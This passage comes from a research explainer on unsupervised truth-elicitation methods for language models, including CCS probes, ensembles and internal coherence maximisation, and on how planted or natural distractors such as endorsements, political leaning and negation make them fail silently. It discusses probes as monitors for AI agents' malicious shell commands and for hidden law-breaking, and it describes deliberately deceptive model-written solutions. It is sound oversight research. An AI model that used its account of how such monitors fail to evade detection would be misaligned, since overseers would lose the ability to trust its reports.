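Training on number comparisons makes the first product large, but it doesn't push the second toward zero, because leaning never varies in those statements. Suppose $\theta$ has length 1 and its cosine is 0.6 with the truth direction and 0.2 with the leaning direction. If the truth direction has length 1 and the leaning direction has length 4, their contributions are 0.6 and 0.8, so leaning decides every answer. A salient distractor can therefore dominate a probe's output even if it had no influence on the probe's training.

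The mixed probe relies on the unsupervised loss to find the prominent features of the hard task and on the easy labels to exclude the wrong ones. But the easy labels can't exclude a feature that is missing from the easy data. For example, a probe could satisfy both parts of the loss by combining a direction that compares numbers correctly with a second that sorts political statements by leaning.

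This suggests choosing easy examples that contain the likely distractors. For LIAR, these could be political statements whose accuracy is common knowledge, with equal numbers of true and false statements from each side. A probe that followed political leaning would then get half of these examples wrong. Canavan and colleagues tried adding more labelled datasets to the number comparisons, but got similar preliminary results on the modified GSM8K problems. The extra datasets came from the same collection of simple factual statements, so they probably didn't include anything like a professor's endorsement.

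Harder tasks may also introduce new distractors. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines how truth directions vary with task difficulty, but its harder statements are longer, and it can't rule out an effect of length. It warns that its probes may learn features that are specific to a task or merely correlated with the truth.

### Adding up many probes

An ensemble combines many probes in the hope that at least one of their directions tracks the truth, even if the most prominent one doesn't. But it is hard to decide how much weight to give each probe without knowing which ones track the truth. Canavan and colleagues tried two weighting rules, each with random directions and with the leading principal components.

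The consensus rule adds probes one at a time. If a new probe agrees with the ensemble on more than half of the training examples, it gets a weight of 1; otherwise it gets a weight of −1, which reverses its answers. This keeps the probes from cancelling out, but it doesn't favour truth over other features. The scores of random probes vary most with the most salient features, so their consensus probably follows those features too.

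The other rule uses the easy task. It measures each probe's AUROC on the labelled number comparisons and sets the weights by

$$w_k \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_k - 0.5}{0.1}\right).$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. But if the other 127 probes in the ensemble are all at chance, it has only 30% of the total weight. Probes with highly variable scores also have more influence than their weights alone would give them, because the ensemble adds up the raw scores.

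The researchers tried to correct for this by rescaling the probes so that each one's scores had the same variance. This made the ensembles less accurate on the problems with a professor's endorsement. Giving each probe equal weight should have helped if the only problem had been that salient directions outweighed the truth. Perhaps the rescaling also amplified many directions that were mostly noise.

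The ensembles sometimes improved accuracy, but not reliably. The clearest success, on LIAR, is also limited because a method can match factual correctness better than political leaning without being very accurate about either.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced it in June 2025 as a way to label a whole dataset without outside help. The idea is that correct labels should fit together, so a model that has seen most of them should be able to predict the rest.

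For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, ICM tries to maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, meaning how much probability the model assigns to each label given the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can give every example the same label, because each label is then easy to predict from the others.

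Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, or one that already has a label, and asks the model for the most probable label given the rest.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if $U(D)$ rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

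The model can then learn from the finished labels, as examples in a prompt or through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on them gave accuracies of 77% on GSM8K and 91% on TruthfulQA, close to the 78% and 92% with correct labels. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM reached 68%, compared with 66% for training on ordinary human labels. CCS was 10 to 28 points behind ICM on these benchmarks, even at its best layer.

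The paper presents mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features satisfy simple consistency rules. Mutual predictability rules out arbitrary labellings, such as one based on a coin toss for each problem, but it may not rule out labels that follow a professor's opinion. If the labels in the prompt always agree with the professor, a model may be able to work out the pattern and predict the next label.

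Such labels could even score higher than the correct ones. Take 100 problems, and suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.99 when the labels follow the professor, but only 0.75 when they follow the mathematics. The sums of the log probabilities are

$$100\ln 0.99 \approx -1 \quad\text{and}\quad 100\ln 0.75 \approx -29,$$

so ICM would prefer the professor. Neither labelling contains a contradiction. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate that the formula rewards the pattern the model finds easiest to continue, whether or not that pattern is the truth.

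The paper's experiments don't include a distractor of this kind. Canavan and colleagues tested theirs with bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM. Bootstrapped prompting had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute, but its failures are only indirect evidence about ICM.

### Poems about the sun

The ICM paper includes a task designed to make the method fail. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentions the word "sun", and they labelled that poem as better. In the prompt, they asked Llama 3.1 70B only which poem was better. ICM recovered the preference no better than chance.

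The paper concludes that ICM can't find a concept unless it is salient to the model. In this experiment, "salient" has little to do with variance in the activations. Whether the first or second poem mentions the sun might well be a prominent feature of the pair, much like "Banana" or "Shed", but nothing connects this feature with the question. People who ask for the better poem don't usually mean the one that mentions the sun, and the model has no way to learn about one person's unusual taste.

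The professor's endorsement causes a different kind of failure. The prompt in that task specifies the target, but methods that can judge the solutions without the endorsement become less accurate when it competes with the mathematics. Removing the endorsement restores their accuracy, whereas removing other features from the poems wouldn't help, because the question still wouldn't indicate that the sun matters. Adding a sentence that explains the preference, or a few correctly labelled pairs, would probably help.

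Both failures can bring accuracy down to 50%, so telling them apart again requires the accuracy on unaltered prompts and the distractor accuracy.

### How much does coherence contribute?

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM explained its high accuracy. A few worked examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. The randomly labelled examples presumably help by clarifying the task and the answer format. A simple method that combined bootstrapping with a check for contradictions recovered 83 to 100% of the gap, without directly optimising mutual predictability.

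The simple methods may still benefit indirectly from mutual predictability, because each new answer depends on earlier ones. But their success suggests that the benchmarks weren't very demanding. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the datasets were roughly balanced and had no feature more salient than the correct answer.

They also found a problem with the TruthfulQA result, because ICM's consistency check on this dataset uses the correct labels to decide which answers must receive the same label. For example, the dataset includes several wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital, and the check requires a method to label them all true or all false. If the model labels one false because it is obviously wrong, the check makes it label the others correctly too, so some information from the correct labels leaks into a supposedly unsupervised method.

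When the same researchers ran the published ICM code, they couldn't reproduce its results on two datasets. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. On a task that asks which of two blog posts a man wrote, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. The original ICM researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs. Stopping at the peak would have given better labels, but finding the peak requires knowing the correct labels.

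A version of ICM for probes searches for labels that a probe can predict after training on the other examples. It performed about as well as CCS, and Shrivastava and colleagues explain that both methods favour directions that separate the two groups by a wide margin. This preference also gives a high-variance distractor its advantage, so there is little reason to expect this version of ICM to resist one.

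In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, one reader described running a similar procedure on a set of moral dilemmas. The resulting labels separated restraint and self-care from assertiveness and duty. The reader compared this to PCA because the procedure seemed to have found a major source of variation among the dilemmas.

ICM does work on some moral questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) report accuracies of at least 81% on everyday moral judgements across four models. However, the correct answers in that dataset are crowdworkers' judgements, so the result doesn't show whether ICM could find the truth when a common human opinion is wrong.

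Methods of this kind also have some theoretical support. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on accuracy for a related method that uses some labelled examples and favours answers that are jointly probable under a pretrained model. The guarantee is stronger when the model's probabilities are closer to the process that generates the correct answers, so it offers little protection if the model assigns higher probability to answers based on a distractor than to the correct ones.

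One of their experiments is nonetheless encouraging. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one individually. Measuring how much related solutions helped to predict one another favoured the honest ones instead. Coherence thus helped to detect errors that the small model had missed. However, each wrong solution only had to look convincing, and the errors did not have to follow a shared pattern of the kind that a professor's endorsement or a political leaning provides.

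Optimizing too much for coherence can also reduce accuracy. Qiu and colleagues repeatedly resampled a small Llama model's answers to GSM8K problems, using its other answers as examples. Over 100 runs with the best setting, average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds, but accuracy in each run's best round averaged 46%. They suspect that the process can settle on answers that fit together well but are often wrong, and they recommend stopping early. As with ICM, choosing the best round requires correct labels.

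## Do probes fail this way when nobody plants a distractor?

Most of the clearest failures so far involve text that researchers added themselves, such as the word "Banana" at the end of an example. Few natural features are as unambiguous as the planted ones or divide a dataset as evenly, so a critic could reasonably say that these experiments reveal little about ordinary use.

Results on some ordinary benchmarks support the critic. Schouten and Bloem planted no distractors in their nine datasets. On five of them, CCS averaged between 87% and 100% accuracy at the answer word, with almost no variation across thirty seeds. Such results should be rare if hidden features as strong as "Banana" were common.

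In a forum post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reply that people may not know when a distractor is present. Their example is a set of questions that all happen to begin with "What" or "Why". They also mention a deeper problem, which is that people may describe what they are looking for in words that rest on an unnoticed misunderstanding.

The post doesn't test the possibility that the reply describes. The first word of a question would act as a distractor, like "Banana", only if its combination with the answer word were so prominent that a probe could learn it instead of the truth. Researchers could check this by scoring the outputs of already trained probes against the first word of each question.

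The benchmark results are also less reassuring than they look, because people design benchmarks to have one clear answer. On Schouten and Bloem's other four datasets, CCS averaged between 54% and 79%. They conclude that CCS is unreliable on datasets that don't isolate a single difference between the halves of a pair. On one of the four, COPA, the most prominent direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant. But they found that direction with their own method, so the CCS probes may not have followed it.

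### Companies, mathematics and shell commands

T5-11B's probes on the topic classification dataset seemed to detect whether a text was about a company, even with the default prompt. Farquhar and colleagues inferred this from the probes' accuracies, but the PCA plot shows no natural groups that would confirm it.

A direct test would use only texts about topics other than companies, and compare those for which "Company" is the wrong option with the rest. A probe that detects companies should reject "Company" and get nearly all of the first group right, but do little better than chance on the rest. A probe that is just weak on other topics should do about equally badly on both groups. The default prompt had no planted distractor, but the researchers chose the even split between companies and other topics.

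Canavan and colleagues found more direct evidence in a dataset they built from two sources. It combines solutions to mathematics problems with political claims that have no factual answer, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct and incorrect solutions very different scores and put the political claims in between. When they plotted the scores from each source separately, they found that CCS, trained on Llama 3.1 70B, had separated the examples by source.

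The plot matters because the study's summary measure can't identify this failure by itself. The measure is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences among the mathematics solutions, with both sources weighted equally:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

$G$ and $P$ are the scores on mathematics and politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. If the averages are +1 and −1, and the scores from each source have a standard deviation of 0.2, the relative confidence is 0.02/1.04, or about 2%. But a method that ignored the source and was far more confident about politics could also score very low. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods scored below 60%, but only some of them had separated the sources.

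Canavan and colleagues call this mixture unrealistic because mathematics solutions and political claims are so different. The result shows that a probe can learn a prominent feature instead of truth even without planted text, but it doesn't show that a subtle pattern would be enough to cause this.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues also tested probes on a dataset of shell commands, which is closer to a practical use. Each example is a sequence of ten commands from an AI agent, and the probe has to tell safe sequences from malicious ones. Unsupervised methods did poorly even when the training data had equal numbers of each. In a post about the study, the researchers attribute this to salient features such as the length of the answer. They don't report how well the probes' scores matched length, so their explanation is an inference from the poor performance.

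An accidental feature could also make a probe look better than it is. In this dataset, 58% of the safe sequences contain at least one command written by a weaker model, and none of the malicious sequences do. A probe that detected only the weaker model's commands would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one in 58% of comparisons and tie in the rest. Its AUROC would be $0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79$, higher than the 0.75 that CCS reached on Llama 3.1 8B with balanced training data. There is no evidence that any probe did this, and the two models' commands may be hard to tell apart. But a good score on this dataset wouldn't prove that a probe had learned to recognise malicious commands.

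### Statements and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The statements were about science and companies, and the model was LLaMA-30B. The table gives their results for three layers:

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output without negation | Average output with negation |
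|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 57% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At the last and fourth-from-last layers, the probes classified nearly every statement without a negation as true and nearly every negated statement as false, although only about half of each group were true. Their average outputs show that they had learned to detect negation. The probe at the eighth-from-last layer also reached a low loss, but its average outputs don't fit a negation detector, and what it learned has not been identified.

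Whole-set normalisation is meant to remove the trace of negation by making the average of each group zero, but a zero average doesn't always hide which group a statement belongs to. Suppose that along some direction, 95% of the statements without a negation lie at +0.1 and the other 5% at −1.9, while 95% of the negated statements lie at −0.1 and the other 5% at +1.9. Both averages are zero, but the sign still identifies the group for 95% of the statements, and a probe with large weights can turn +0.1 into an output near 1. In addition, the probes Levinstein and Herrmann reported were small neural networks with 100 hidden neurons, which can separate groups in ways that a linear probe can't.

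Here the probe learned negation, which nobody planted as a distractor, but this differs from the "Banana" case. Negation distinguishes the two halves of each pair, so it plays the role of the answer word. The experiment shows that normalisation can fail to remove that difference, not that the probe learned some unnoticed property of the questions.

The paper also tested supervised probes. After training only on statements without negations, they scored 37 to 41% on negated scientific facts, compared with 81 to 83% on the originals. A probe that ignored the word "not" would score just under 20%, because it would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original. The probes therefore fell between ignoring negation and handling it correctly. Training on the original facts and on labelled negations of the company statements raised accuracy on the negated facts to only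 53 to 60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann infer that the supervised probes had learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. They don't identify the feature, but accuracy well below 50% is better evidence for their inference than accuracy at chance would be. Bürger and colleagues later described a truth direction that reverses under negation, which would explain the below-chance accuracy.

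Distractors that nobody planted are a problem for probes in general. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several that other researchers have reported, including negation, the text's probability and style, and scenarios related to deception. Researchers who have labels can at least add examples in which the unwanted feature doesn't match the truth.

### Could researchers list the candidates and choose one?

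Burns has defended the unsupervised approach by arguing that only a few features behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and then choose among them, even if the first probe doesn't find the truth. A model that predicts human text often benefits from representing whether a statement is true and whether people would call it true, but rarely from representing whether Bill Gates would agree, unless the prompt mentions him.

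Researchers could find one feature with a low loss, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until they run out of candidates. Burns expected there to be two to eight candidates, so one to three bits of information would be enough to choose among them. Even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, wouldn't seem very different to Burns.

Some of those bits might not require labels. On questions that no person can answer, a probe for human opinion should give outputs near 0.5, while a probe for what a more capable model has worked out should give outputs near 0 or 1. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the CCS loss rewards extreme outputs. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair can lower its loss by outputting 0.99 and 0.01, regardless of how certain the model is. A CCS probe for human opinion might therefore also give extreme outputs on these questions.

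Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A more capable model might represent the beliefs of many people and groups, the views of other AI systems, and even the views of a system almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the question at issue, since imagining being wrong is useful for reasoning. These candidates could agree on every question that people can check. Some features might also become prominent only with certain prompts, so the list could omit the feature researchers want.

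They acknowledge that they have no solid empirical evidence for this. They also find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters they simulate, in which case a search would have to look for that difference specifically.

Levinstein and Herrmann also suggest hybrid properties, such as "true and commonly believed", as candidates for what a probe might learn. The probabilities that a statement has and lacks this property sum to one, but CCS compares a statement with its negation. When a truth is little known, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for this property would output 0 for both and have a consistency term of 1. Common belief alone is a more serious candidate, because people who have a view on a question usually accept one of the two statements and reject the other.

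Marks distinguishes between viewpoints and XORs. There may be few enough viewpoint features, like "true according to Alice", for researchers to handle, but there would be too many arbitrary combinations like "true XOR ends in 'Banana'". Thirty features of a text have over a billion XORs, so choosing one would take about thirty bits instead of Burns's one to three. Marks would be more optimistic about CCS if the XORs turned out not to matter in practice.

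Shah expects such strange XORs not to be very salient. Shah replied that Alice's viewpoint is a much less strange feature, because it is useful for a model to represent. That makes viewpoints easier to list, but may also make each one more likely to be prominent. Shah favours contrast pairs and linear probes with labels, and sees no strong reason to expect unsupervised methods to work better.

### Why the failure is silent

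Without labels, a low loss doesn't show that a probe tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had very low losses but accuracies close to chance, while some of Roger's probes classified well despite high losses. Agreement between seeds doesn't show it either, since probes on Chinchilla consistently predicted Alice's opinion when the prompt stated it.

Some failures can be detected from the proportion of statements a probe labels true. For example, someone who expects about half of the statements without negations to be true should be suspicious if the probe labels 97% of them true. But a probe that separates an even mixture of mathematics and politics statements by source will label about half of them true, which looks plausible.

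Testing a probe on questions people can answer, before applying it to questions they can't, won't reveal that it has learned common opinion if common opinion is right about the test questions. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody has labelled examples of violations that people can't recognise, so the probe's failure could stay hidden until it had catastrophic consequences.

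### A worked version of the sanity checks

Farquhar and colleagues propose testing new methods with altered prompts and measuring accuracy against features other than knowledge. Researchers can combine these tests with the paper's other comparisons to check a probe before they trust it. For example, they might want to classify medical claims and have 400 labelled claims that resemble the unlabelled ones.

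1. Set aside 120 claims for testing. Train CCS with fifty seeds on the rest, using unaltered prompts, and train a supervised probe on the same activations. Suppose CCS averages 84% and the supervised probe scores 92%.
2. Plant a feature. Add "A colleague says yes" to a random half of the true claims and a random half of the false ones, and "A colleague says no" to the others. Then train all the probes again.
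3. For each CCS probe, report its accuracy against the truth and against the colleague's answer.
4. Report all fifty seeds, not just the one with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat the test with several other wordings of the unaltered prompt, chosen before seeing any results.
6. Run the PCA probe on the same activations.

The planted feature could lead to several outcomes:

| CCS accuracy on the truth | CCS accuracy on the colleague's answer | Supervised accuracy on the truth | Interpretation |
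|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 95% | 91% | CCS follows the colleague |
| 52% | 51% | 91% | CCS follows something else or has found nothing |
| 52% | 51% | 55% | The added text may have made the truth hard to extract |
| 83% | 51% | 91% | CCS resists this feature |
| 83% on 20 seeds, 52% on 30 | 51% on 20 seeds, 95% on 30 | 91% | CCS can learn either feature |

In the last case, averaging over the seeds would give about 64% accuracy on the truth and 77% agreement with the colleague's answer, which would hide the split. If accuracy on the unaltered claims falls from 84% to 66% with another reasonable wording, the original result depended on a choice of wording that the researchers couldn't have made without labels. If the PCA probe also scores 84%, the result is little evidence that the consistency condition helped.

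Researchers can repeat the comparisons between seeds, wordings and methods on the unlabelled claims. Disagreement between the probes is a warning sign, but they could also agree because they all learned the same distractor.

Passing the planted test shows only that the probe resists one feature at one strength. Researchers could repeat the colleague's answer several times, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice's opinion, to find out how much repetition makes the probe fail. They could also compare the probe's outputs on the unaltered claims with features such as length, source and first word. This can reveal a distractor that nobody planted, but only if they measure that feature.

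### How confident the critics are

In their post, Farquhar and colleagues say they are over 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies (ways of making AI systems do what people intend). They are 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. These figures come from a poll of five of the paper's six authors and date from the time of the original experiments, before most of the newer methods existed. They cover only direct usefulness, and the paper still suggests that contrast pairs may help researchers interpret models.

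The post lists three developments that would substantially change its position. One is a demonstration that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates. Another is an unsupervised loss whose logic gives strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge. The third is an objective way to tell whether a method's recovered features include that knowledge. According to the post, there is no evidence that CCS has recovered the model's own knowledge, because a simulated character could also agree with human labels on most of the questions in a dataset.
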